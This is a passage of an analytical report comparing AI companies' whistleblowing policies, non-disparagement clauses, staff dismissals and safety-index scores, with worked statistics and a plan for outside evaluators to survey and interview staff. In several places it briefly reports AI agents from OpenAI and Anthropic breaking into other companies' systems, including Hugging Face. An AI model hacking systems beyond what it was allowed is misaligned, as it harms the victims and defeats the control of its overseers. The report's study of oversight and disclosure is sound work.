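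If Kim's account is accurate, xAI is the clearest case in which bad treatment of staff and poor safety conduct go together. But it is weak evidence that one predicts the other, because outsiders learned of his dismissal only after most of these failures. His lawsuit could still help explain the failures, especially if it produces internal documents that show who ignored which warnings.

### Which came first

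The table sets out the order in which outsiders could have learned of the main events.

| Company | Staff practice | External conduct that followed | Does it fit a link? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Gag clauses acknowledged and renounced, 2024 | Pause commitment dropped, then incidents disclosed and training delayed, 2026 | No for promises; yes for disclosure |
| Google | Gebru and Mitchell leave, 2020–21 | Bard launched despite objections, 2023; late Gemini report, then fuller reporting, 2025 | Yes at first; less so recently |
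| Meta | Gag clause enforced against Wynn-Williams, 2025 | Chatbot guidelines exposed, 2025; fuller safety framework, 2026 | Yes for the chatbots; no for the framework |
| xAI | Monitoring software and Project Skippy, 2025; Kim's lawsuit, 2026 | Late safety report for Grok 4, 2025; sexualised images, 2026 | Yes, but the lawsuit came too late to help |

The table gives mixed support to the rule that companies with restrictive staff contracts are slow to disclose safety information. Anthropic disclosed its security incidents quickly after dropping its restrictions, and Meta, which still enforces them, changed its chatbot guidelines only after a leak. But Google improved its safety reports while keeping a gag clause. Anthropic probably also disclosed quickly because OpenAI had just fared badly when the victim of a breach announced it first.

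The records support the other rule well, that companies behave better when outsiders are watching. Anthropic started searching for incidents after OpenAI's disclosure. Google faced criticism before it published the missing model card. Meta changed its guidelines in response to a question from Reuters, and xAI published its prompts in response to embarrassing failures. But if every company responds to exposure, an evaluator can't tell a careful company from a careless one by whether it responds. The companies differ in how much outside pressure they need and how much they do beyond the minimum. For example, Anthropic looked for incidents that nobody had accused it of, whereas Meta removed passages that a reporter had already seen.

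### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the speed of automated AI development. By September, according to Nolan, more than 1,300 people had signed, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic.

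Staff had become much more willing to speak since the "Right to Warn" letter of 2024. Only 13 people signed that letter, and the four who still worked at OpenAI did so anonymously. In 2026 Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, openly compared a coming explosion in AI abilities to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction", as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports. A large group also protects its members, because a company can dismiss one critic far more easily than several hundred.

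Signing the letter did not always take courage, though. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists Amodei, chief scientists and company co-founders among the signatories. Anthropic pointed out in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that some of its senior leaders had signed. An Anthropic employee who signed was agreeing with the boss, and a colleague who disagreed may have found it harder to say so. The signatories were also asking for government action, and did not accuse their employers of anything. The AI Daily Brief notes the complaint that they wanted Washington to stop work the industry could stop itself.

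The letter therefore shows that many employees could publicly support a policy, but not that they could safely report a botched test. The number of signatures from each company is a poor measure of openness unless an evaluator also knows how many people work there and what their managers thought of the letter. A signature from a company whose leaders opposed the letter would be stronger evidence of openness than one from Anthropic.

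Staff pressure may have had some effect on the companies' actions. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated their security incidents, partly in response to the growing concern. The incidents alone might have led to the same steps. Sam Altman said the Hugging Face breach was the first he had felt "viscerally". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee and co-founder of an AI standards non-profit, told Fortune that the changes were a good first step but that the industry needed predictable slowdowns that others could verify.

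### Companies with no known cases

The Future of Life Institute found no public record of whistleblowing, retaliation or disputes over NDAs at DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, or Mistral, a French one. They look better than Anthropic on a simple count of cases, but outsiders only hear of a case if somebody talks.

This is a form of *selection bias*, in which the cases researchers can see differ systematically from the rest. For a dispute to reach the public record, an employee has to notice a problem and object, the company has to react badly, and someone has to tell a reporter, a court or the public. Fear can prevent several of these steps, and a settlement with an NDA can keep a case hidden even after the employee has hired a lawyer. As with hotline reports, the worst employers may therefore have very few known cases.

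Larger companies also tend to have more public disputes, even if they treat their staff no worse. If one employee in 10,000 at every company went public with a complaint each year, a company with 100,000 employees would average ten cases a year, and one with 1,000 would average one every ten years. The smaller company would have about a 60% chance of no cases over five years. Google's long list of disputes partly reflects its huge workforce, and some of them, such as Woodall's, have nothing to do with AI safety.

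Reporters also pay more attention to some cases than others. According to Fortune, Coxon's resignation post passed 100 million views within days, while Sharma's drew about one million in its first 48 hours. Fortune also reports that Jan Leike's 2024 post, which it describes as nearly identical to Coxon's, drew only 6.1 million. The difference probably has more to do with the public mood in September 2026 than with how badly any of the companies had behaved. A dispute at a company that gets little press coverage, or whose staff write in Chinese, may never reach the people who compile these lists.

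Few cases of staff mistreatment at Chinese AI developers are publicly known, and one at Alibaba, which also builds AI models, suggests that retaliation is one reason. In 2021 a woman who worked at Alibaba said in a public post that her manager and a client had sexually assaulted her, and that the company had ignored her when she complained internally. Alibaba dismissed the manager, but it also dismissed ten people who had publicised the matter inside the company, and later dismissed the woman herself, accusing her of spreading false information. Outsiders know about the case only because her post spread too widely for Alibaba to contain it.

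xAI shows how quickly a nearly clean record can change. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, when its entry on whistleblowing at xAI contained little except the leak about Project Skippy. Kim's lawsuit became public a week later. Nothing about xAI's treatment of its staff need have changed in that week.

An absence of cases is more reassuring at a company whose employees have recently criticised it in public and kept their jobs, because outsiders then have some reason to think that staff can speak up. Outsiders have little evidence of this kind about DeepSeek or Mistral.

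## Published whistleblowing policies and cross-company scores

Outsiders may be able to read a company's rules for staff who raise concerns even when they know of no disputes there. Written rules are easier to compare than lawsuits and resignations, and two non-profits have scored the rules. But a good policy is easy to write, and outsiders can seldom see whether managers follow it.

### OpenAI's policy

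OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, replaced a three-page version from October 2024. The new policy is 13 pages long and separates misconduct, such as fraud or harassment, from "AI safety concerns", such as gaps in testing or a failure to follow the company's safety framework.

Someone who reports misconduct should hear back within two business days and get an update within 30 days. An investigator gathers documents and interviews the people involved. The company may follow up 30 to 45 days after closing a retaliation case to check whether anyone has punished the person who made the report.

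OpenAI handles safety concerns through a lighter process than misconduct reports, so an engineer who thinks a test was rushed is promised less than a colleague who reports a false expense claim. The compliance team consults experts and considers whether the right people made the decision with enough information. It can then pass the matter to senior leaders or a board committee. OpenAI states that this review is "not considered a formal investigation", and sets no deadline for it. There is a reasonable case for the difference, since many safety disputes are about judgement and involve no broken rule. Intentional breaches of safety policy do count as misconduct.

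Staff may always report to regulators, the police, Congress or another outside authority without telling OpenAI first. This does not extend to journalists or independent evaluators such as METR, although EU law protects some public disclosures. The policy also lists unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to third parties as misconduct, and OpenAI (2026) says that revealing trade secrets remains forbidden except in legally protected disclosures. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed two researchers, who say it did so partly because of their contact with outside safety organisations. The policy's protection for outside reports would not have covered that contact.

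The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is a non-profit, co-led by Karl Koch, that advises people inside AI companies. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's new policy the most comprehensive at any frontier company, and counts 8 of the group's 13 recommendations as at least partly met. It also notes that the policy gives staff no stated right to appeal, leaves unclear how independent the compliance team is from executives, and does not commit OpenAI to reporting how the system is used. AIWI warns that US employees usually cannot enforce a promise in an internal policy in court.

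### Anthropic's narrower policy

Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy in December 2025. It covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. Other concerns fall under policies that Anthropic has not published, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Staff can report anonymously through a system run by NAVEX, the hotline supplier. Reports go to the executive responsible for the framework, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that executive. The channel also seems to be open to research partners and organisations that evaluate Anthropic's models, which would be unusual and useful.

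The reporting policy can protect employees only when they report breaches of commitments that are in the framework. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause and updated the reporting policy to match. Before then, an employee who thought the company had ignored the pause commitment could have reported a breach. Afterwards there was no such commitment to breach. The updated policy did add reporting channels and a way to ask informally about possible violations, so an evaluator who read only that policy would have seen an improvement.

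Anthropic has also committed to monitoring and reviewing how well its reporting system works. AIWI says no other frontier company had publicly made this commitment. Figures on use would help show whether staff actually report problems through the channels available to them. The research on hotlines found that a healthy number of reports can be a good sign. AIWI notes that Anthropic has informally shared some information on use in a review with METR, but neither company regularly publishes such figures.

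### What companies say about gag clauses

The Future of Life Institute surveys AI companies for its AI Safety Index and asks whether their contracts contain non-disparagement or confidentiality clauses that could deter staff from disclosing safety concerns. Google, Meta and xAI have not published full whistleblowing policies, so their answers are among the few direct statements outsiders have. The table combines the answers the institute published in winter 2025 with those from 2026.

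| Company | Answer on clauses that could deter safety disclosures |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | No such restrictions |
| OpenAI | Confidentiality clauses limit some public disclosure, but not reports inside the company or to regulators; non-disparagement only where both sides agree to it |
| Google | Clauses limit public disclosure only (2025; no changes reported in 2026) |
| Meta | Appears to have left the question blank (2026) |
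| xAI | Appears to have left the question blank (2025); did not return the 2026 survey |

Google's answer fits what its London staff have said about the clause against criticising the company, which suggests that Google was candid with the Institute, even though the clause keeps information from the public. Meta answered most of the other questions about whistleblowing, so its blank answer to this one is more noticeable than if it had skipped the whole section. The blank may only mean that lawyers disliked the wording.

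Another question asked whether companies protect staff who go to regulators, accredited journalists, civil-society groups or other outsiders when internal channels fail. OpenAI chose the strongest option, "Full", and added a note that its policy protects disclosures to government agencies. Outside the EU, the policy does not protect staff who talk to journalists, so anyone who read only the chosen option would think OpenAI's staff had more protection than they do.

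### What the law already requires

State law already requires some of these measures. California's SB 53 limits what contracts can forbid and requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on any investigation. According to AIWI, companies must also report on whistleblowing to their officers and directors every quarter and tell staff about their rights every year. Illinois's SB 315 contains matching rules on retaliation and anonymous channels, according to the Future of Life Institute, and requires independent audits.

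Signing the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI is one way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Under Measure 8.3 of the code, one example of a healthy risk culture is informing workers every year about the whistleblower policy and making the policy easy to find, for instance on the company's website. The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would extend protection to staff elsewhere in the United States. Congress had not passed it by January 2026, and later that year Sayidali and colleagues were still urging lawmakers to act.

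Until it does, staff who use an internal channel may be taking a risk. AIWI points to a Supreme Court ruling that the anti-retaliation rules of the Dodd-Frank Act, a major US financial law, don't cover people who report inside their company but not to the SEC. Even an excellent internal channel could therefore lead staff to give up legal protection they would have had by going to a regulator.

Once a law requires a practice, following it is much weaker evidence of a company's character. Suppose that without a law, 20% of careless companies and 60% of careful ones have an anonymous reporting channel. Having one then has a likelihood ratio (careless to careful) of 20 ÷ 60, or about 0.33, which is fairly good evidence that a company is careful. If a law raises those shares to 94% and 98%, the ratio becomes 0.96, and having a channel is almost no evidence at all. But lacking one becomes stronger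 evidence that a company is careless, because that ratio rises from 80 ÷ 40, or 2, to 6 ÷ 2, or 3.

OpenAI published its revised policy the month SB 53 took effect and included a link to the California Attorney General's hotline. This looks more like compliance than a change in attitude, though OpenAI would probably have had to write something similar whatever its motives. Its 2024 policy came before the law, but the Future of Life Institute noted that OpenAI published it only after the press exposed its non-disparagement clauses. AIWI credits Anthropic with being the first to publish without pressure from regulators or a scandal. This is a little generous, because California had already passed SB 53, which was due to take effect two weeks later.

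Commitments that go beyond the law are more informative than those it requires. SB 53 does not protect public criticism, so Anthropic's promise not to use non-disparagement clauses to discourage it was voluntary. OpenAI's policy opens the anonymous channel to all staff, whereas SB 53 covers only those who work on critical safety risks. But AIWI found no commitment in OpenAI's policy to the monthly updates, quarterly reports or annual notices that the law requires. OpenAI may provide them in practice, and an evaluator could check by asking to see one.

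### How the Future of Life Institute scores policies

For the Summer 2026 edition of the index, the Future of Life Institute scored each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items. It took most of the items from international standards and added some about AI. The items fall into five groups: reporting channels, protection from retaliation, investigations, oversight of the whistleblowing system, and AI safety. The final score is the average of the five group scores.

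Anthropic scored 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7, and no other company scored more than 1.0. The leaders did well on channels and protection but badly on oversight. None of the nine companies got any points for measuring how well its whistleblowing system works or for having an outside body certify it.

The gaps between the top three scores are too small to mean much. OpenAI received zero for anonymous two-way reporting, although its policy describes a system that lets investigators and an anonymous reporter exchange messages. Full marks on that item would raise its score from 5.4 to about 5.6, level with Google. AIWI considers OpenAI's policy more comprehensive than Anthropic's, whereas the Institute scored Anthropic higher. The two assessments are not fully independent, because AIWI supported the Institute's research on whistleblowing policies.

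A low score may mean only that the Institute found no information. Mistral says it has a formal whistleblowing policy and an anonymous channel, but it has not published the policy and scored 0.5. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, returned the survey but skipped the whistleblowing section, and scored zero.

The index treats reporting culture separately from policy. The Institute compiles a record of known whistleblowing cases, the use of NDAs, remarks by leaders, leaks and safety-related departures, but does not publish a score for it. Its ideal includes an anonymous staff survey. Reviewers from a panel of seven experts read the record alongside the policy score and information on the company's structure, then give one grade for governance. They decide for themselves how much weight to give each part.

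This lets reviewers take account of context, but it makes the grade hard to interpret. Reviewers mentioned OpenAI's dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister when explaining their governance grades, although the company denies that it was retaliation. The Institute also counts having few public leaks as a good sign, reasoning that staff can then resolve problems internally, but fear can also keep leaks down. Reviewers disagreed about what to conclude when a company had no known cases.

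### Meta's good marks and its conduct

Meta's score of 4.7 is not far behind the leaders'. The Institute gave it full marks for listing the kinds of retaliation it forbids, for training staff and for protecting people who report breaches of its safety framework. Some of this credit was for plans, since Meta said it was still developing the procedure for reporting such breaches. Reports would go to its chief AI officer and its director of alignment and risk, among others.

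Meanwhile, Meta was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams. The Institute's reviewers concluded that this and other attempts to suppress dissent undermined a reasonable policy, and gave Meta a D+ for governance.

Readers of the individual items would have had some warning. Meta scored 0 on the item for stating that NDAs and non-disparagement agreements cannot block safety-related whistleblowing, while Anthropic and Google each scored 9 and OpenAI scored 7. But that item is one of 29, and full marks on it would have raised Meta's total by only about 0.3. Because the total is an average, a detailed list of forbidden reprisals can easily make up for not promising this, even though the promise would matter most to a former employee with concerns to report.

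Meta could also be sincere in both its policy and its enforcement, if it wants staff to report problems internally but is determined to stop them from talking in public. In that case, the policy score might help predict whether Meta's managers hear about a fault, but it would be a poor guide to whether the public does.

### SaferAI's score for speaking up

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk, scored the frontier safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). One criterion is whether the company has "a strong speak-up culture", but the score depends on what the framework commits the company to, and the researchers caution that written commitments may not match practice.

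| Company | SaferAI, speak-up culture | Future of Life Institute, policy quality |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90% | 5.7 |
| xAI | 75% | 1.0 |
| OpenAI | 25% | 5.4 |
| Google | 0% | 5.6 |
| Meta | 0% | 4.7 |

Only Anthropic does well on both. xAI earned its 75% because its framework promises whistleblower protections, including for reports to government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. But when the Institute asked xAI in 2025 which forms of retaliation its policy explicitly prohibits, xAI chose "None of the above". OpenAI lost marks because its framework contains no commitment against retaliation, even though its separate whistleblowing policy includes one. Google and Meta scored zero largely because they keep such rules in other documents.

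The two scores therefore differ mostly because the assessors read different documents. An evaluator could use one score to present xAI as a good employer for whistleblowers or the other to criticize it.

Across all 12 companies in SaferAI's data, the ranking for speak-up culture has a correlation of about 0.55 with the ranking for the whole framework. Speak-up culture makes up less than 1% of the total score, so the correlation is not simply due to this overlap. But the test is rough, because half of the companies scored zero for speak-up culture. It also cannot show whether companies with better speak-up rules keep more of their promises, because the total measures what companies have promised.

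### Comparing nine companies

The index lets readers check whether companies with better whistleblowing policies also get better marks for safety. The table shows each company's score, with its rank in brackets. Tied companies share the average of the ranks they occupy. "Current Harms" is the grade for how safely a company's existing products behave, based on factors including model tests, privacy, serious incidents and military use.

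| Company | Policy quality | Overall score | Current Harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 (1) | 2.66 (1) | B− (1) |
| Google | 5.6 (2) | 2.01 (3) | C (2.5) |
| OpenAI | 5.4 (3) | 2.28 (2) | C (2.5) |
| Meta | 4.7 (4) | 1.32 (4) | D− (6.5) |
| xAI | 1.0 (5) | 0.65 (7) | F (8.5) |
| Alibaba | 0.5 (6.5) | 0.87 (6) | C− (4.5) |
| Mistral | 0.5 (6.5) | 0.33 (9) | F (8.5) |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 (8.5) | 0.47 (8) | D− (6.5) |
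| Z.ai | 0.0 (8.5) | 0.88 (5) | C− (4.5) |

A *rank correlation* measures how closely two rankings agree, on the usual scale from −1 to 1. To calculate it for policy quality and overall score, take the difference between each company's two ranks, square it and add up the results. The sum is 25, so for nine companies

rank correlation = 1 − (6 × 25) ÷ (9 × 80) ≈ 0.79.

This formula is slightly inaccurate when companies tie, but correcting for the ties still gives 0.79. With the same correction, the other comparisons come out as follows:

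| Policy quality compared with | Companies included | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | All nine | 0.79 |
| Current Harms | All nine | 0.60 |
| Current Harms | All except Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | −0.43 |
| Current Harms | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI | 0.97 |

The Current Harms results depend heavily on which companies are included, even though the overall result looks impressive. Without the top three, companies with better policies tend to have worse grades, mainly because Z.ai and Alibaba did fairly well on harms with almost no known policy, while xAI did badly with a slightly better one. But policy scores of 0.5 or less are the most likely to reflect missing information. If the four companies with those scores are left out, the rankings agree almost perfectly, as the last row shows.

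Nine companies is also a very small sample. Even with no real relationship, chance would produce a correlation stronger than about 0.7, positive or negative, roughly one time in twenty. The 0.60 for Current Harms is weaker than that. For the five companies in the last row, random rankings would agree as well about one time in sixty, but this is less persuasive because other comparisons were also tried.

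The overall score includes the governance grade, which reviewers based partly on the policy, and this overlap could inflate the correlation. Taking that grade out of the average leaves the nine companies in the same order, so the correlation stays at 0.79. Reviewers who were impressed by a company's policy might still have graded it more generously in other areas, and removing one grade wouldn't correct for that.

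Openness is a more serious problem, because a company that publishes a lot and answers the survey gives the Institute more to reward in both its policy score and its safety grades. The five companies that returned the 2026 survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Z.ai) are also the top five overall. Whether a company answered has a rank correlation of 0.87 with the overall score and 0.70 with Current Harms, both higher than the correlations for policy quality.

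The Risk Assessment grade, which covers internal and external testing, correlates most closely with policy quality, at 0.95. Testing is the part of external safety conduct that most needs checking, so this is the best evidence in the index for a connection. However, the grade also depends on what companies disclose about their tests. The four companies that received an F are also the four with policy scores of 0.5 or less, and all are based in China or France. The Institute suggests that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary commitments because their regulators expect different things of them. Local custom could therefore explain both low marks, even if how a company treats its staff is unrelated to how well it tests its models.

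Changes over time support the same conclusion. In the winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute placed xAI fourth with 1.17 and Meta sixth with 1.10. In summer 2026, after Meta had begun answering the survey and xAI had stopped, Meta rose to fourth and xAI fell to seventh. Other reasons for the changes included Meta's fuller safety framework and the sexualised images people made with Grok. But as far as is known, Meta's treatment of critics had not improved enough to predict its rise.

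The summer of 2026 offered a small test of whether the policy scores predict conduct. Anthropic's and OpenAI's scores were only 0.3 points apart when the Institute stopped collecting evidence in June. When break-ins by both companies' models came to light that summer, Anthropic told the public before any victim did, but OpenAI spoke only after Hugging Face, a victim of its models, had done so.

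## How an outside evaluator could use staff practices as evidence

If a company lets an evaluator inside, the evaluator can read the contracts people sign and ask them what happens when they object, and so learn more than the company's published policies reveal. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord promising to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

### The White House accord

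Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the accord. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, they agreed to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, and to give the responsible staff enough power to keep models from hacking other systems. They also accepted third-party evaluation and an independent board committee to review progress reports on their company's controls. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it.

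How much an evaluator could learn depends on what the company lets them see. Homewood and colleagues, who wrote about outside reviews before the accord, sort a reviewer's sources into four levels. The lowest is documents such as organisation charts and public statements, and the higher ones include staff interviews and tests of the company's systems. In their minimal version of a review, an accounting firm looks only at the lowest level. This is cheap and protects the company's secrets, but the firm learns nothing about what staff experience. The terms Duball reports are broad enough that a company might try to satisfy them with such a review.

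Duball also mentions no protection for employees who talk to the evaluator, and a promise to admit an evaluator is less useful if employees are afraid to help. Koch and two co-authors point out that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Korbak, who had been METR's contact, two days after OpenAI's president signed the accord.

### The order of work

An evaluator with real access could proceed as follows:

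1. Choose the conduct to forecast, and estimate it from the company's safety record alone.
2. Obtain contract and exit-agreement templates, hotline statistics and dismissal records.
3. Survey all staff anonymously.
4. Interview current and former staff whom the evaluator has chosen.
5. Compare what staff say with what the company did and what it told outsiders.
6. Revise the estimate and record it with a date.

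Writing down an estimate before reading the contracts prevents an evaluator from counting the same evidence twice. Otherwise, an evaluator who has just read a harsh exit agreement may rate the company's testing lower because of it, then count the agreement again as separate evidence. The estimate might be a 50% chance that the company will take more than 15 days to disclose its next serious incident. Other people can later check whether the staff evidence made the estimate more accurate, and after enough such forecasts, evaluators could replace guessed likelihood ratios with measured ones.

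### Contracts, hotline figures and dismissals

The evaluator should ask for every version of the contracts the company has used with employees and contractors in each country over the past few years. Managers can add terms to a standard form, so the evaluator also needs a random sample of signed agreements with the names removed.

The Future of Life Institute's company survey contains a question that an evaluator could reuse. It offers four answers about clauses that might deter safety disclosures:

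- The company has none.
- Its clauses limit only public disclosure.
- It has clauses but has promised in writing never to enforce them against safety disclosures.
- It has clauses and enforces them.

An evaluator inside the company can check the company's answers and ask for numbers. OpenAI, for example, could disclose how many mutual non-disparagement agreements it has signed. Two with former executives would mean little, but forty with former safety researchers would be a serious warning.

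Hotline figures need similar detail, because research on other companies links heavier hotline use to fewer lawsuits. The Future of Life Institute wants companies to track how long investigations take, how many reports are anonymous, how often people appeal, how many suffer retaliation and whether those who report are satisfied with the result. It names Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens among large companies that are open about their internal reporting systems, for instance by publishing annual statistics, so AI companies would have trouble arguing that all such figures are too sensitive to share. The figures still need interpreting, since a rise in the share of anonymous reports could mean that staff have become more afraid to give their names, or just that the company has advertised the anonymous channel better.

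Dismissal records let the evaluator compare people who raised concerns with people who did not. Suppose that over two years a company dismissed 6 of the 60 employees who had formally raised a safety concern (10%), and 20 of the 400 in similar jobs who had not (5%). Even if everyone's risk were 5%, six or more of the 60 would be dismissed by chance about one time in thirteen. The evaluator would therefore need to read the six employees' files and check how the company treated others it accused of the same offences.

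Managers can also punish people through pay, promotion and the work they assign, so the Institute thinks companies should watch for retaliation for at least 12 months after an investigation ends. All nine companies in its 2026 index scored zero on that item. An evaluator could check for retaliation instead by comparing, a year later, the pay rises and performance ratings of people who had raised concerns with those of their colleagues.

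A company may refuse some of these requests. An invited evaluator can't compel it to comply, though government agencies sometimes can. The Straits Times relays a *Washington Post* report that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has opened a broad investigation into safety practices at Anthropic and OpenAI. An evaluator without such powers can at least publish a list of what the company withheld.

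### Which restrictions matter most

The practices that staff dislike most may not be the best evidence about safety. For each restriction, the evaluator can ask which secret it protects and whether a narrower rule would protect that secret equally well.

| Restriction | Secret it could protect | Narrower rule that might do | Value as a warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging all access to model weights | The weights | None obvious | Low |
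| Recording all employees' screens | Weights and code | Log only the systems that hold them | Low, unless managers use the recordings to find critics |
| Ban on publishing hazardous test results | Details that could help someone build a weapon | Publish the conclusion but not the method | Low, unless regulators cannot see the results either |
| Ban on criticising the company | None that an NDA would not cover | An NDA | Moderate, mainly for disclosure |
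| Ban on unapproved contact with evaluators | Code and unreleased models | List what staff may share, and have the evaluator sign an NDA | High |
| Ban on reporting to regulators | Very little, since regulators can keep trade secrets confidential | An NDA with a carve-out | High |

The last column is a judgement, because nobody has measured how common these restrictions are at careful and careless AI companies. It is based on how directly each restriction could keep a safety problem from the people who need to know about it.

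The evaluator can test whether a broad clause is only boilerplate by proposing narrower wording. A company that used the clause out of habit loses nothing by accepting the change. If the company refuses, it should be able to name a secret that the narrower wording would expose.

The Future of Life Institute scores companies on two of the more informative practices. Anthropic and Google received full marks for protecting staff who report AI risks to outside safety bodies and regulators, while OpenAI and Meta received zero. Anthropic, Google and Meta received full marks for protecting staff who report that the company deceived evaluators, regulators or the public, while OpenAI received 2 out of 10.

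The evidence behind these scores predates OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026, so OpenAI's low marks would have been a reasonable warning of trouble between the company and staff who work with outside safety organisations. The marks are less useful for predicting how OpenAI treats the evaluators themselves, since it later admitted several as assessors. OpenAI's zero also seems harsh, because its policy does protect reports to government agencies. Google's full marks rest on the company's own answers to the Institute, which the Institute cannot verify.

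### The 70% standard

The Future of Life Institute's description of good practice includes an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree with the statement "I can raise safety concerns without fear", and no credible case of retaliation in the past 24 months. The Institute mentions no such survey in its 2026 entries for OpenAI, Google and Meta, so an evaluator would probably have to run one.

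The 70% figure is a convenient target, and reaching it doesn't show that a company tests its models well. Up to 30% of staff could still be afraid, and they could all work in the same place. If nobody on the 50-person testing team of a 1,000-person company agrees with the statement, but 80% of the other 950 people do, the company still meets the target, with 760 people, or 76%, agreeing. An evaluator should therefore report results separately for the teams that test models, handle incidents and deal with regulators. The evaluator should combine very small teams so that managers can't work out who said what.

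Many people will not answer at all. Suppose 40% of staff reply and 80% of them agree that they can speak without fear. The evaluator knows only that

40% × 80% = 32%

of all staff agree. The other 60% of staff did not reply. If none of them would have agreed, the true share is 32%, and if all of them would have, it is 32% + 60% = 92%. The company could be far below the standard or comfortably above it, even though a press release could truthfully say that 80% of respondents felt able to speak.

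| Staff who reply | Respondents who agree | Possible share of all staff | Meets the 70% standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80% | 32% to 92% | Unknown |
| 90% | 80% | 72% to 82% | Yes |
| 80% | 50% | 40% to 60% | No |

When 80% of respondents agree, the company is certain to pass only if at least 87.5% of staff reply. Few voluntary surveys get that high a response rate, and the rate in the survey of unionised plumbers and pipe workers was only 22%.

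It would be risky to assume that people who don't reply resemble those who do. Frightened employees may doubt that the survey is anonymous and ignore it, while contented ones may not bother. The evaluator can narrow the range by choosing a random sample of the people who did not reply and making a determined effort to reach them, perhaps by offering a short phone call with an independent interviewer. If half of that sample agrees with the statement, the best estimate for the whole company becomes

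32% + (60% × 50%) = 62%,

which is below the standard. This estimate is only as good as the follow-up sample, and all these calculations assume that people answer honestly. An employee who thinks that managers will see the answers has an obvious reason to say she isn't afraid.

The statement also doesn't cover whether anyone acts on a concern. *The New York Times* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had ignored staff's worries about the security of its models months before its agents attacked Hugging Face. Duball, who relays the report, adds that, according to company emails, executives had asked for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. If that is right, the employees did speak up, and some might have agreed that they could do so without fear. A better survey would also include questions about whether staff had seen a safety concern change a decision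 in the past year, and whether they had noticed a problem and not reported it.

### Self-censorship in interviews

Interviews allow follow-up questions that surveys don't, but the employee has to trust the interviewer. Homewood and colleagues call it *self-censorship* when employees voluntarily withhold information from an outside reviewer or alter it. Employees may do this because they fear punishment, think that nothing will change, worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement, or want to protect the value of their shares.

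Shared rewards, as well as fear and confidentiality agreements, can keep staff from being candid. Homewood and colleagues cite a study in which employees acted dishonestly as a group when they shared a reward. At an AI company, a successful release could be such a reward. If five members of one team all say that the testing was thorough, their accounts may be no more convincing than one member's. The evaluator would do better to ask people from other teams who saw the same tests but gain less from the release.

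Reading staff messages does not fully solve the problem, because employees who know a reviewer is reading may move sensitive discussions elsewhere. Messages sent before the company announced the review are more useful. Interviews can still be useful too. Homewood and colleagues also note that employees may tell an outside reviewer about problems they have not shared with senior management.

Staff interviews are much better evidence when the evaluator, rather than the company, chooses the interviewees. Suppose 200 people work on testing and security, and 20 of them know that the company suppressed a bad result. If the evaluator interviews 20 people at random, there is about an 89% chance of reaching at least one who knows. If only half of those who know would admit it, the chance of hearing about the result is still about 66%. If the company picks the interviewees, it can reduce that chance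 to zero. Homewood and colleagues recommend that companies appoint a liaison to save reviewers time, which seems sensible as long as the liaison only handles logistics and does not choose the interviewees.

The sample should also include former staff, because some of those with the strongest concerns may have left. The evaluator should select these former staff from a full list of leavers, since those who have criticised the company in public are easy to find but unlikely to be typical.

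### Protecting the people who talk

Homewood and colleagues propose some simple remedies, such as offering private interviews that staff believe are anonymous and telling staff what they are expected to share. They also suggest bonuses for complying with the safety framework and penalties for breaking it. These incentives could backfire in a review, because an engineer who would lose her bonus by revealing that her team skipped a test has one more reason to keep quiet.

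California's SB 53 does not protect staff who report to an independent evaluator. The evaluator should therefore ask the company to agree in writing, before the review starts, that:

- current and former staff may share confidential information about safety with the evaluator without a manager's approval;
- the company will not try to find out who said what;
- the evaluator may publish the fact that the company interfered, even if the details stay confidential;
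- the evaluator may return a year later to check whether the company has dismissed or demoted any of the people interviewed.

Such terms are realistic, at least in part, since Anthropic has agreed to let its employees share confidential information with METR.

An anonymous source can still be identified when few people know what they reported. If only three engineers saw a failed test, a report that mentions it puts all three under suspicion. The evaluator could use the interview as a lead, find the same result in the test records, and cite only the records. Interviewing many people for the same length of time also helps, because managers then cannot identify a source from the interview schedule.

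Evaluators have their own reasons to keep quiet. Homewood and colleagues warn that reviewers who want to keep a large client, or who sell it other services, may be too generous. They add that organisations such as METR and Apollo Research know a great deal about advanced AI but, when the paper appeared in 2025, had no experience of checking whether a company follows its own rules. Law firms are skilled at interviewing but understand less about the models. Legal privilege may also protect their findings from disclosure, which benefits the company more than the public. A joint team could combine these skills, but at least one member would need to be free to publish.

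### Comparing accounts with conduct

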